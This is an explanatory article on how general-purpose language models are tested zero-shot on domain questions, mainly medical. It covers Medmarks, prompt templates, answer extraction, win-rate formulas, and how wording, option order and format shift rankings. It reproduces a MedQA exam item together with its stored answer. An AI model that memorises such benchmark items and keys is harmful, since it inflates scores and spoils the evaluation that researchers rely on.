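# Zero-shot evaluation of general-purpose language models on domain question answering

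## What is a zero-shot test on domain questions?

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce new text piece by piece. In a zero-shot test, the tester gives the model an instruction and a question, with no solved examples or further training on the task, and marks the reply. Domain question answering means answering questions that need specialised knowledge, in fields such as medicine, law, finance or engineering. Researchers put the same few hundred or few thousand questions to many general-purpose models, which are trained on broad data and not adapted to one field, and rank the models by score. They like this setting because it costs little to run and looks the same for every model.

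In medicine, for example, *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tests and ranks 61 models on 30 open question sets. One of those sets is MedQA, which Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020, *What Disease does this Patient Have?*) collected from medical licensing exams. A single MedQA question is enough to show how such a test works.

### One question from start to finish

One exam question describes a 27-year-old man who has had pain on urination for three days and had unprotected sex on a recent trip to Cancun. His urine contains white blood cells and tests positive for leukocyte esterase, an enzyme those cells release, but the culture grows nothing. The options for the most likely cause are (A) *Chlamydia trachomatis*, (B) systemic lupus erythematosus, (C) *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* and (D) *Treponema pallidum*, the bacterium that causes syphilis. The dataset stores A as the reference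 answer, and the tester marks the model's answer against it. Jin and colleagues gathered 12,723 such questions from real and mock US exams, deleted one wrong option at random from each to leave four, and shuffled the order. They kept 1,273 questions for testing, 10,178 for training and the rest for development.

A script now inserts the case and its options into a prompt template, which is the wording and layout shared by every question in the set. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, used a very short template. It had a line reading "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about" and the subject, then the question, then the word "Answer:". Warner and colleagues used the prompt that came with each dataset if there was one, then looked to two public evaluation toolkits, and wrote their own only when neither source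 had a prompt. Where a prompt did not fix the form of the answer, they added a short instruction to think step by step and present the answer in a set way. These prompts are all zero-shot, because the instruction can be any length as long as it contains no solved question.

The tester must also choose the model's settings. The main one is temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each next token (a word or part of a word). At zero, the model always picks the most probable token. There is no agreed value for testing. Warner and colleagues followed each developer's recommendation, so they ran the medical model MedGemma 27B at 0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at 1.0. They also capped replies at 32,000 tokens. MiroThinker 1.5 30B hit the cap in 13% of its evaluations, and a reply cut off there may not include an answer.

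Answer extraction is the rule that finds the final answer in the model's reply. For the man with the painful urination, that reply might be the letter A, the words "Chlamydia trachomatis", or two pages of working with the letter somewhere near the end. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided the problem by generating no text. They compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token and took the highest, which leaves no room for working. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, took the first capital letter in the model's final answer. Applied to a bare "Chlamydia trachomatis", that rule would return C, which is tuberculosis. Warner and colleagues accept the letter, the exact text of the option, or both together. They wrote this more lenient rule after noticing that models were losing marks for correct answers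 because of bad formatting. Even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt called for something concise. Their rule can still miss a correct answer in the middle of a paragraph.

The model gets 1 for this question if the extracted letter is A, and otherwise 0. Accuracy is the average of those marks over the whole set. Warner and colleagues used 1,270 MedQA questions, so each question is worth just under 0.08 of a percentage point. They ran most of their multiple-choice sets three times, reshuffling the options for the second and third runs. Their mean MedQA score was 78.4%. In 2020, the best system that Jin and colleagues tried, which first searched medical textbooks for evidence, got 36.7% on the US questions.

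With one dataset, ranking the models means sorting them by accuracy. With thirty, someone has to decide how to combine the results. Warner and colleagues chose a mean win rate. On each dataset a model earns 1 for every other model it beats, half for a tie and nothing for a loss, and the average of these is its win rate there. The overall figure weights each dataset by the logarithm of its size:

mean win rate = Σ [log(N) × win rate on the dataset] ÷ Σ log(N)

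Here N is the number of questions in a dataset, and the sums run over all datasets. The logarithm limits the influence of large datasets, so one with 12,800 questions counts only about twice as much as one with 100. On the 19 datasets with checkable answers, Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first with 0.663, ahead of GPT-5.1 with 0.640 and Grok 4 with 0.634. These scores are shares of comparisons won, not of questions answered correctly, and they would change if a new model were added, even if every existing answer stayed the same.

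### The same question in four settings

Testers could have put the Cancun case to a model in other ways. This is what the model has to work with in each:

- Zero-shot: an instruction to choose one letter, the case, and the four options.
- Few-shot: the same, preceded by a few solved questions, for instance one about a 57-year-old man with weakness in his right arm and leg, with its answer (a mutation in the gene SOD1) filled in.
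- Task fine-tuning: exactly the zero-shot text, but given to a model that the tester has first trained further on the 10,178 MedQA training questions.
- Retrieval of documents: the zero-shot text plus a passage that a search program found, here a few lines from a medical textbook on how chlamydia shows up in men's urine tests.

Only fine-tuning on the task changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Solved examples in a prompt affect only the reply to that prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) orders the settings by how much task data they use. Fine-tuning typically uses thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, few-shot prompting as practised in the paper uses 10 to 100, and zero-shot uses none. The paper also calls zero-shot "unfairly hard" in some cases, because a bare instruction can leave the form of the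 answer unclear. Multiple-choice questions mostly avoid this problem, since the options show what an answer looks like.

"Retrieval" can mean fetching documents or fetching solved examples. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) compared zero-shot, few-shot and retrieval-augmented prompts on one model, GPT-4o-mini. Its search step fetched the five most similar solved examples, so by the definitions above its retrieval-augmented prompts were few-shot prompts with well-chosen examples.

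Some datasets supply a document with every question. PubMedQA pairs a research abstract with a question whose answer is yes, no or maybe. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, a 2022 paper on medical question answering, calls this kind of task "closed domain" and MedQA "open domain", because MedQA items don't include the evidence. A PubMedQA prompt with no solved examples is still zero-shot, even though it includes the abstract.

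### The models and the questions

The models in a ranking differ in how their developers trained them. A base model has learned only to continue text. Given the Cancun case, it may produce an answer or another exam question, since both are plausible continuations. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow requests and answer in a set form. A reasoning model is trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. The length varies a good deal. In the Medmarks runs, GLM 4.7 used roughly 2,700 tokens per response and GPT-5.1 fewer than 500. A specialist model has been trained further on material from one field, though not necessarily on the test's own task. MedGemma, for example, is Google's general-purpose Gemma 3 with added medical training. The categories overlap, and Baichuan M2 is both a specialist and a reasoning model.

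The two main kinds of question are multiple-choice and open-ended. A multiple-choice question has a short list of possible answers, so a simple program can mark the reply. An open-ended question has no list. Without its four options, the Cancun case would be open-ended. A model might reply "chlamydial urethritis" or write a paragraph on what to test for next, and a grader would have to decide whether that agrees with the stored answer, "Chlamydia trachomatis". The grader can be a string match, a score for overlapping words, a person, or another language model, which researchers call an LLM judge.

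Warner and colleagues used LLM judges for nearly all their open-ended sets, usually two per set to avoid depending on one judge's biases. For exam questions in a set called CareQA, the judge compares the reply with the reference answer and returns four true-or-false verdicts, including whether the core claim is right and whether the reply contains a critical error. HealthBench consists of 5,000 health conversations with no single reference answer, and the judge checks the model's reply against criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation. A few tasks fall between the two kinds, such as medical calculations, where the model must produce a number unaided but a program can check it, usually allowing an error of 5%.

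### How the setting developed

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, presented GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained only to continue web text. They tested it on translation, summarising and factual questions without training it on these tasks, and called the tests zero-shot. However, for translation and factual questions they put example pairs in the prompt to show the model the form of the answer, which would now count as few-shot. GPT-2 answered 4.1% of the factual questions correctly, and the researchers judged its zero-shot performance far from usable in practice.

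A year later Brown and colleagues, introducing the much larger GPT-3, pointed out that the older usage was ambiguous and split it into zero-, one- and few-shot by the number of examples in the prompt. They illustrated this by asking for the French translation of "cheese" with no solved examples, then one, then several. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, reprints the illustration. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

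The same year, Hendrycks and colleagues applied the method to school and professional subjects. Their test, MMLU, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. They tested GPT-3 only with zero-shot and few-shot prompts, to measure what a model had learned in its general training. The largest GPT-3 scored about 37.7% zero-shot and 43.9% with up to five examples. The smaller versions did no better than guessing, which gives 25%.

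Later subject tests followed MMLU's pattern. *Measuring Massive Multitask Chinese Understanding* (2023) compares models by zero-shot accuracy on Chinese questions in medicine, school subjects and other fields. In that test, ChatGLM 6B scored lower on every school subject when given five solved examples than when given none.

In 2020, zero-shot was usually the weaker way to prompt a model. Two developments narrowed the gap. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) introduced instruction tuning in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They rewrote more than 60 existing datasets as plain-language instructions, trained a 137-billion-weight model on them, and tested it only on types of task they had excluded from that training. For instance, they tested translation on a version trained without any translation datasets. In zero-shot tests, the resulting model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3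 on 20 of 25 datasets. That count is based on the best of several instruction wordings, which they picked using labelled development questions, so the evaluation used a little task data.

Kojima and colleagues then put "Let's think step by step" at the start of the model's answer, let it write out its working, and used a second prompt to get the final answer. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, this raised an OpenAI model's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% with no solved examples in the prompt. The sentence did not help on everyday-knowledge questions, and accuracy on one such set fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. Reasoning models are now trained to write out their working even without this sentence in the prompt.

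"Zero-shot" still describes only the prompt and the fact that the tester did no training on the task. It does not describe how the developer trained the model beforehand. Wei and colleagues kept whole task types out of training to test on them, but other developers don't have to. A model may have been trained on thousands of similar exam questions, or on the test questions themselves, which researchers call contamination. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a task from its prompt or recognises it from training.

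The MedQA training questions are free for anyone to use. Warner and colleagues packaged MedQA and seven other sets so that developers can train models on them directly, and tested the package by training Qwen3 4B, a small general-purpose model, on three of the eight. A model trained this way would receive the Cancun case in exactly the same prompt as in a zero-shot test.

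## Why are models ranked this way, and what does the score contain?

Researchers have good reasons for ranking models with zero-shot tests, though each reason holds only up to a point.

### The case for testing without examples

Zero-shot testing needs no training set, and in many fields nobody has published one. Only eight of the 30 question sets in Medmarks come with training questions. M-ARC, one of those without, has 100 questions in total. A tester who trained models on half of them would have 50 left for ranking, each worth two percentage points, while zero-shot testing keeps all 100. The lack of training questions is a good reason not to fine-tune, but a weak reason to avoid few-shot prompting, since an expert could write five solved questions in an afternoon. It also doesn't apply to some of the most popular sets, such as MedMCQA, which is drawn from Indian medical entrance exams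 and has 182,822 training questions.

Closed models are a bigger obstacle. Companies that keep a model's weights private often let outsiders only send prompts and read replies. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) had no access to the base models behind GPT-4 and Claude for *HELM Lite*, a broad test suite from Stanford. They also stopped measuring how well models' confidence matches their accuracy, because many newer models no longer exposed their probabilities. Every model can take a prompt, so prompting is the one method that allows GPT-5.1 and an open model to be compared in the same table.

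Zero-shot rankings don't measure one of the main advantages of open models, that users can train them. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) tested models on spotting laws that French court decisions rely on without citing them. SAUL-7B, a small model trained on legal text, answered yes 95% of the time zero-shot and scored 0.03, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After training on labelled examples, it scored 0.47, the best in the study, so a court choosing by zero-shot score would have rejected the model that turned out best. The gap may be smaller on other datasets, because the researchers deliberately made this one hard by filtering it with OpenAI's o3.

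Cost is another reason to test models zero-shot. Warner and colleagues ran 66 of their 71 entries on rented or donated hardware. At $2 an hour for each Nvidia H100 chip, they estimated the cost of all the automatically checkable sets at $7,141, or about $108 per entry. The cheapest entry cost about $2 and the most expensive $937. Training every model on every task would cost far more. *LexRel* (2025), a test of how well models extract legal relationships from Chinese civil cases, evaluated seven models only zero-shot because of training costs. Only the models with 8 and 14 billion weights also got a second treatment.

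A single zero-shot procedure doesn't always fit every model, and testing can be slow and expensive. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), a ranking on Arabic questions, used zero-shot prompts with the models' thinking switched off, and left out every model that didn't allow this. In another post that year, Stanford CRFM warned that a model can take days or weeks to answer a large test set, and that a strong LLM judge can cost thousands of dollars. Medmarks' open-ended ranking covers only 12 models. Its first release, Sophont's *Medmarks v0.1, a new LLM benchmark suite of medical tasks*, gave time and cost as the reasons for testing so few.

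Another argument for zero-shot testing is that it resembles ordinary use. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash doesn't first type out five solved dermatology questions. Stanford CRFM made the related point that all the models in its Arabic ranking were instruction-tuned and did not need examples. The resemblance is only partial, though, because people with a rash don't supply four possible diagnoses with one guaranteed to be correct, as a multiple-choice question does. And a company that builds a product on a model can write a long prompt with examples and documents. Warner and colleagues acknowledge that their suite leans heavily towards questions answered in a single turn.

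The last argument is that fine-tuning can teach a model the quirks of a dataset. Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, point to evidence that models can often answer popular multiple-choice sets without seeing the question. The options must therefore contain clues, perhaps because the correct one tends to be longer or more carefully worded. A model fine-tuned on 10,000 questions by the same exam writers could learn such clues, and its score would then overstate what it knows about medicine.

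Zero-shot testing removes only the tester's part in this problem, because developers can still tune a model towards the test in advance. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) discuss this as "training on the test task" in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*

Zero-shot models now score above older fine-tuned ones, but the scores are not always comparable. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, reports that Qwen3-8B got 88.9% zero-shot on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, against a published 64.0 for Legal-BERT, an older legal model fine-tuned on the task. But Qwen3-8B answered a two-way version of the problem, which is much easier than the original with its many possible labels, and the two figures are different kinds of score. The paper warns against reading them as a win for Qwen3-8B.

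### Medmarks as a running case

Medmarks has 71 entries for 61 models because some appear more than once. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120b has three entries, for low, medium and high reasoning effort, and Qwen3 30B appears in several versions compressed to save memory. Five models are proprietary and six are specialized for medicine.

Warner and colleagues used only datasets that anyone can download. By their count, only 14 of the 35 datasets in MedHELM, the most similar earlier suite, are fully open, so outsiders can't repeat most of it. They also trimmed some sets to save money, using 6,000 of the 819,000 questions in one set on medical billing and diagnosis codes.

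Every model gets the same prompt for a given dataset, but sampling settings differ because the team followed each developer's recommendations. Where there was no firm recommendation, as with the Llama 3 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, the team used community settings or common defaults. The proprietary models ran at their default reasoning effort, which was medium for GPT-5.1, high for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and no thinking for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

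The ranking therefore compares models roughly as they come out of the box. That choice is defensible, but it affects the ranking, since gpt-oss 120b ranks 19th of the 71 entries at low effort and 11th at high effort.

### What a win rate depends on

The 30 datasets use different kinds of score, and averaging an accuracy with a judge's rating makes little sense. Liang and colleagues therefore chose the mean win rate, which depends only on which of two models did better, but they noted that the figure means little without the list of models compared.

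Medmarks describes its win rate in two ways. The formula in the paper's appendix seems to compare models once per dataset, so a model gets the same single win whether it beats a rival on MedQA by 0.1 points or by 20. According to MedARC's *Computing Win Rates*, the documentation for the project's software, the program instead compares two models on each question, using each model's average mark over repeated runs and counting a tie as half a win.

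The published win rates fit the finer count better than a count by dataset. The top entry scores 0.663, and Gemma 3 4B, one of the weakest, scores 0.321. Counting wins by dataset would put a model that ranks near the top on most datasets close to 1 and a weak model close to 0.

The arithmetic explains why the numbers bunch together. Suppose two models each answer every question once, for a mark of 0 or 1, with accuracies p and q. The first model wins where it alone is right and loses where the other alone is right, so its wins minus its losses come to p − q. Every other question is a tie. Its win rate against the second model is then

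½ + (p − q) ÷ 2

and a ten-point lead in accuracy gives just 0.55.

A count by dataset can reorder the existing models when the pool changes. In this invented example, the pool starts with only X and Y, and then two models are added that each score 65% on all three datasets.

| Model | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Win rate with two models | Win rate with four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 80% | 60% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
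| Y | 75% | 75% | 70% | 0.33 | 0.78 |

Model X beats model Y on two of three test sets and ranks first. Models added later beat X on the third set and never beat Y, so Y moves into first place even though the answers from X and Y are the same as before.

Counting wins by question is safer. If each question gets one right-or-wrong mark, adding a model changes every model's win rate but can't reorder the existing models, because each win rate depends only on the model's own accuracy and a pool total that is the same for all. Medmarks is only partly protected, because it runs each question three times and gives a model that is right all three times a full win over one that is right twice.

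Published win rates also change between releases. In Sophont's first release, with 46 models and 14 checkable datasets, GPT-5.1 ranked first with a win rate of 0.656. In the May 2026 release, with 61 models and 19 datasets, it ranked second with 0.640. GPT-5.2 was ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the first release (0.649 to 0.632) and slightly behind it in the second (0.624 to 0.626). Both the set of models and the questions had changed, so we can't tell from these figures which change was responsible.

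Win rates are also unsafe to compare across the two halves of Medmarks. Qwen3 8B has a win rate of 0.502 on the checkable sets and 0.363 on the open-ended ones, where it comes last. It may well be worse at open-ended questions, but it also faces only 11 opponents there, nearly all of them stronger, while its opponents on the checkable sets include many weak models.

Win rates are also harder to rig than plain averages. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many datasets a developer would have to train on to bring a model to the top of a ranking. For MMLU's 57 subjects, the median was 44.5 under a mean win rate and 16 under a plain average. A plain average counts all 70 points of a jump from 30% to 100% on one subject, while a win rate counts at most one extra win per rival. They counted wins by dataset, so the result may not fully apply to Medmarks.

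### A ranking from law

*Magis-Bench* (2026) ranks 23 models on 74 questions from eight exams held between 2023 and 2025 to select judges in Brazil. The exam boards wrote the questions and supplied the official marking rubrics, which serve as references. The researchers chose the models, which they describe as state of the art, and had four leading models mark every answer against the rubric.

The score is the share of available points a model earned, so unlike a win rate, it doesn't depend on which other models were tested. No model reached 70%. The four judges ranked the models almost identically, with an agreement of 0.984 on a scale from 0 to 1. Marking one model with one judge cost between $4.43 and $5.91 on average, so marking the whole ranking cost roughly $400 to $550. There are only 74 questions, though, so the topics the examiners chose in a few years have a large effect on the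 scores.

### Three steps to a correct mark

Whether the final figure is an accuracy, a win rate or a share of points, it starts from marks on single answers. To earn a mark, a model has to know the answer or be able to work it out. It has to express the answer in the form the prompt asks for. And the grader has to recognise it. As a rough formula,

score = share of questions known × share of those expressed as asked × share of those recognised

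Suppose model A has learned the answers to 80% of the questions, and 90% of those answers get through the last two steps. Its score is 0.80 × 0.90 = 72.0%. Model B has learned only 75%, but 99% of those get through, so it scores 0.75 × 0.99 = 74.3%. B ranks first, even though A has learned five more answers per 100 questions. A would rank above B only if more than 92.8% of its learned answers got through.

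A model can realistically lose a tenth of its answers this way. Warner and colleagues gave models a calculator and a code tool for 1,100 medical calculations. With these tools, GLM 4.7 failed 219 questions it had got right without them. In 46.6% of those cases, its final message contained no answer that the program could read. That is about 100 questions, or 9% of the set.

The same thing happens without tools. In Liang and colleagues' ranking, GPT-4 Turbo had the best score on MedQA but finished below the older GPT-4 overall. They attribute this to GPT-4 Turbo following instructions less well, even though their prompts included solved examples. They defend strict marking because a program reading the output needs the right format. On that view, B deserves first place if software will read the replies, but A is the better choice if a doctor will.

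It isn't always clear which step failed when a model gets a question wrong. Medmarks gives no credit for a reply that has the wrong letter followed by the text of the right option. The model may have known the answer and mislabelled it, or been confused about the question.

The formula makes two simplifications. One is that it ignores guessing, which earns an average of a quarter of a mark per four-option question. If A and B guess whenever they don't know, and each model's guesses get through at the same rate as the answers it knows, A scores 76.5% and B 80.4%. B's lead grows from about two points to about four because B knows less and so gains more from guessing.

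The formula also treats the steps as independent, which means formatting failures are equally likely whether or not the model knows the answer. This is probably wrong. Warner and colleagues found that models usually write more on questions they get wrong, so replies that hit the length limit are likely to be ones the model would have gotten wrong anyway. If the 10% of A's replies that fail on formatting were mostly on such questions, A would get credit for more than 90% of what it knows and could score higher than B.

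A single score can't separate what a model knows from what it loses in answering. A result of 72.0% fits a model that knows 80% of the answers and loses a tenth of them, but also one that knows 72.7% and loses almost nothing. Sharma and colleagues try to measure knowledge without asking for an answer. They cut off sentences from scientific papers just before a technical term and check how highly the model ranks the right next word. For instance, a sentence about reinforcement learning stops at "the use of an Experience", and the next word is "replay". The test needs no answer format, so it can be used on both base models and chat models.

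For artificial intelligence, the results correlated at 0.99 with results from a test the researchers based on a textbook. But predicting a term in a sentence is a narrower skill than choosing a diagnosis, so a model could predict terms well and still be unable to use what it knows.

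## How much do the wording and layout of the prompt change the ranking?

A tester writes one template and applies it to thousands of questions, so any quirk in it touches every score. That doesn't always matter for a ranking. If a new wording costs every model three points, all the scores fall and the order stays the same. The order changes only when a wording suits some models better than others:

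score of model m with prompt p = overall average + effect of m + effect of p + interaction of m and p

Changing the prompt can reverse the ranking of two models only if it affects their scores differently. Studies of prompts often report how far scores move, which combines this difference with any shift common to all models. A large swing in scores is therefore weak evidence against a ranking until someone also checks whether the order changed.

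### Wording, delimiters and spacing

Models respond differently to the same rewording. *State of What Art* (2024) compared 20 models on 39 tasks using many paraphrases of each instruction, and both the scores and the ranking of the models changed considerably. Layout matters too. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) describes variations a human reader would barely notice, such as upper or lower case, one space or two, and letters or Roman numerals for the options.

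In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) tested ten layouts of this kind on eight small open models and 52 tasks. Their standard prompt included two solved examples. They measured sensitivity by spread, the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy across the layouts. A model that scores 71%, 66% and 58% under three layouts has a spread of 13 points.

They also compared two ways of getting an answer. In one, the model writes its answer and a program checks for an exact match. In the other, the program ranks the possible answers by the probability the model gives them. Every model's accuracy varied less across layouts when the program ranked probabilities. The difference was largest for Gemma 2 9B, whose accuracy was 0.66 ± 0.03 with ranked probabilities and 0.55 ± 0.32 with written answers. It was second of the eight models by one method and fifth by the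 other. Some of the lost accuracy with written answers probably comes from answers in an unexpected form, which is as much a problem of answer extraction as of the prompt.

Methods for making models less sensitive to the prompt only partly work. Batch calibration estimates how much a model favours each answer across a batch of questions and subtracts that bias. It reduced spread on six of the eight models, but it assumes that the possible answers are about equally common, and it did badly when one answer made up 90% of the set. That assumption usually holds for exam keys but often fails for legal yes-or-no tasks. Further training on varied layouts raised accuracy a lot but reduced spread on only one model.

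A single space before the option letters can change a model's score. Most language models treat "A" and " A" as different tokens, so a tester who compares the probabilities of the option letters has to choose one. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.5% on MMLU without the space and 63.9% with it. Putting the letters in parentheses changed either figure by less than a point. Printing the options before the question lowered the score by about 16 points, probably because the model then processes the options without the question as context.

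*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing only the character that separates solved examples, say from a comma to a line break, moved MMLU scores for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models by as much as 23% in either direction. The choice of character could put any of the models in the lead, and larger models were no less sensitive to it. Zero-shot prompts have no solved examples to separate, so the result doesn't apply to them directly. It does give reason to doubt few-shot rankings, and to doubt that adding examples is a safe way to make a zero-shot ranking more stable.

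### Roles and requests to reason

Many prompts begin by telling the model that it is an expert. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 20 models and seven question sets covering arithmetic, everyday knowledge and reading. It used eight roles, including mathematician, physician and engineer, and placed the role before the question, after it or split around it. Each role prompt also asked the model to think step by step. The study compared these prompts with the question alone and with the question plus "Let's think step by step".

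These are the results for five of the models on AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra problems with five options each. The places are out of all 20 models.

| Model | Question alone | With "Let's think step by step" | With the best role and placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.1% (1st) | 85.0% (1st) | 86.2% (1st) |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.3% (2nd) | 67.7% (8th) | 82.7% (2nd) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.4% (4th) | 76.4% (2nd) | 70.9% (7th) |
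| GPT-4o-mini | 67.3% (7th) | 69.3% (6th) | 78.7% (4th) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 20.9% (19th) | 23.2% (19th) | 67.3% (8th) |

The effect of a prompt depends heavily on the model and the task. GPT-4.1-mini stayed first whatever the prompt, but one added sentence moved GPT-4.1 from second to eighth. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the same sentence lowered Gemma 2 9B's score from 88.6% to 47.6% and its rank from fourth to 17th. With a role prompt, Gemma 3 12B scored 44 points higher on algebra than the 23.2% it got with the step-by-step sentence, but 34 points lower on OpenBookQA than the 85.4% it got with the question alone.

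Some of these swings can't be due to ability. Gemma 3 12B scored 20.9% on AQuA-RAT, about what guessing earns with five options, yet it got 86.2% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. With the plain prompt, the model probably replied in a form that the scoring program misread. Khan and colleagues didn't analyse the errors, so this is a guess.

The role figures also have a selection problem. Khan and colleagues published only the best role and placement for each model on each question set, and they gave some models more tries than others. They tested each role in three placements. OpenAI's smaller models got all eight roles, for 24 tries. The open models got only the two roles they picked most often when asked, for six tries, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got only the role that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini, for three tries.

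Trying more prompts raises the best score even if the roles have no effect. If scores vary randomly around a model's average with a standard deviation of two points, the best of 24 tries will be about 3.9 points above the average, the best of six about 2.5, and the best of three about 1.7. Role prompts beat the stronger of the two baselines in about two-thirds of cases, and picking the best of several tries explains some of that, but it can't explain a difference of 44 points.

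A single phrase assigning the model an absurd role can sharply lower its score. GPT-4o-mini's score on the algebra set fell from 78.7% to 20.1% when the prompt said it was a poet, but did not fall when the prompt said it was a politician. Replacing "expert" with "amateur" usually lowered scores by a few points.

None of the seven sets tests professional knowledge, and Khan and colleagues left out reasoning models, so the effect on a ranking of current medical or legal models could well be smaller.

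### Solved examples

Adding solved examples to the prompt usually helps, as it did for GPT-3, but the results are less clear for public-service questions. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) built CitizenQuery-UK, a set of 22,066 questions that people might ask about benefits, tax, immigration and other services, with reference answers. A language model wrote the questions and answers from the government website gov.uk. The researchers tested 11 models with no examples and then with three, using 7,355 questions for most models and 500 for the four ChatGPT models.

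Their score rewards answers that match the reference fact by fact. If the reference contains K facts, and a reply makes K̂ claims of which S have support in the reference, then

precision = S ÷ K̂  and  recall = the smaller of S ÷ K and 1

and the score, called F1@K, is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). A reply with ten claims, five of them supported, against a reference with five facts has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and a score of 0.67.

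Majithia and colleagues report that average scores fell when they added examples. The average over the 11 models fell only slightly, from 0.813 to 0.810, with six models scoring lower and five higher. The ranking changed much more. Claude 4.5 Haiku stayed first, but Llama 3.1 8B dropped from third to eighth and Qwen3 32B rose from fourth to second. By the published averages, 14 of the 55 pairs of models swapped order.

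Some of those swaps are noise. Two of the ChatGPT models were less than 0.001 apart without examples, a gap too small to detect with 500 questions. Llama 3.1 8B's fall from 0.842 to 0.797 on 7,355 questions is too large to be noise. The examples were short, in the style of gov.uk, and Llama's replies became shorter too, from 8.4 more claims than the reference to 5.0 more. Six models wrote less when they had examples, and five of them scored lower. A shorter reply has fewer chances to cover the reference facts, so a model can lose marks by copying the style of the examples.

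Examples can be useful even when they don't raise the score. Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025) found in *DOVE* that examples make a model less sensitive to the other choices in the prompt.

### The order of the options

Warner and colleagues measured the spread between each model's best and worst scores across three runs, two of them with the multiple-choice options shuffled. Smaller models generally had larger spreads, but the strongest models' scores also varied. On the 100-question M-ARC, Grok 4 had a spread of 0.11, or 11 questions.

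Runs differ even with a fixed order, so Warner and colleagues ran the set again without shuffling for three leading models:

| Model | Spread with shuffled options | Spread with a fixed order |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The order clearly affects Grok 4's results more than chance would explain. For GPT-5.1, the difference is two questions in 100, which could be chance. The spreads are rough because each comes from only a few runs.

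Averaging over several answer orders mostly removes the problem. In *Mind the Gap*, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 61.5% on MMLU across shuffled orders, the same as with the original order. A ranking based on a single order and a small question set is less reliable, because the positions of the correct answers alone can put two models ten points apart.

The number of options also matters. MedBullets, another medical set in Medmarks, has a four-option version and a five-option version with one more wrong answer per question. A model sure of its answers should score about the same on both. Many models scored clearly lower with five options, especially the smaller ones, and Grok 4 lost more than the other leading models. Some loss is expected because random guessing scores 25% with four options and 20% with five. The people who build a dataset choose the number of options before anyone tests a model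 on it, as Jin and colleagues did when they cut MedQA to four.

### Picking a letter or scoring the option texts

The largest differences come from a choice that readers of a ranking rarely see. In the letter format, the prompt lists the options and the model picks A, B, C or D. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the program measures how probable the model finds each option's text as a continuation. For the man back from Cancun, it would compare "Chlamydia trachomatis" with "systemic lupus erythematosus" and the other two, without the model ever seeing them side by side. Long texts get lower probabilities simply because they contain more tokens, so testers usually divide by length:

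score of an option = (1 ÷ number of tokens) × Σ log P(token given the question and the tokens before it)

The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer.

In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models zero-shot on eight question sets in both formats. On MMLU, the models averaged 63.6% with letters and 40.1% with cloze. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most likely next event in an everyday scene, they averaged 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with cloze. Lee, Jung and colleagues argue that a question such as "Which of the following is a renewable energy source?" makes little sense without its options, while a half-finished story leads naturally into its ending. Most exam questions in medicine and law are of the first kind, so letters suit them better.

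Solved examples narrowed the gap between the formats, but models given ten examples in a less suitable format often scored lower than they did with no examples in the format that suited the task.

Nearly all the models did better with the same format on each question set, so most of the difference comes from the prompt and not from how particular models respond to it. The format moves scores by 20 or 30 points but may leave much of the order intact. The order is less reliable when a ranking mixes base and instruction-tuned models. *FIN-bench-v2* (Kytöniemi, Piha and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests in Finnish, provides every multiple-choice task in both formats because earlier work had found that base models usually do better with cloze and instruction-tuned models with options in the prompt. A ranking in one format alone would favour one kind of model.

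Lee and colleagues go further and use a small classifier to choose the format for each question. This raised zero-shot accuracy, but they trained the classifier on the training questions of the same eight sets, and its input includes the index of the answer along with the question and options. A ranking built this way would use far more information about the task than a zero-shot test is supposed to.

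### Changing several things at once

Most of these studies vary one feature and hold the rest fixed, which can mislead. In *Mind the Gap*, the extra space added 2.5 points when the options had letters and nothing when they had numbers, so testing only numbered options would not have revealed the effect.

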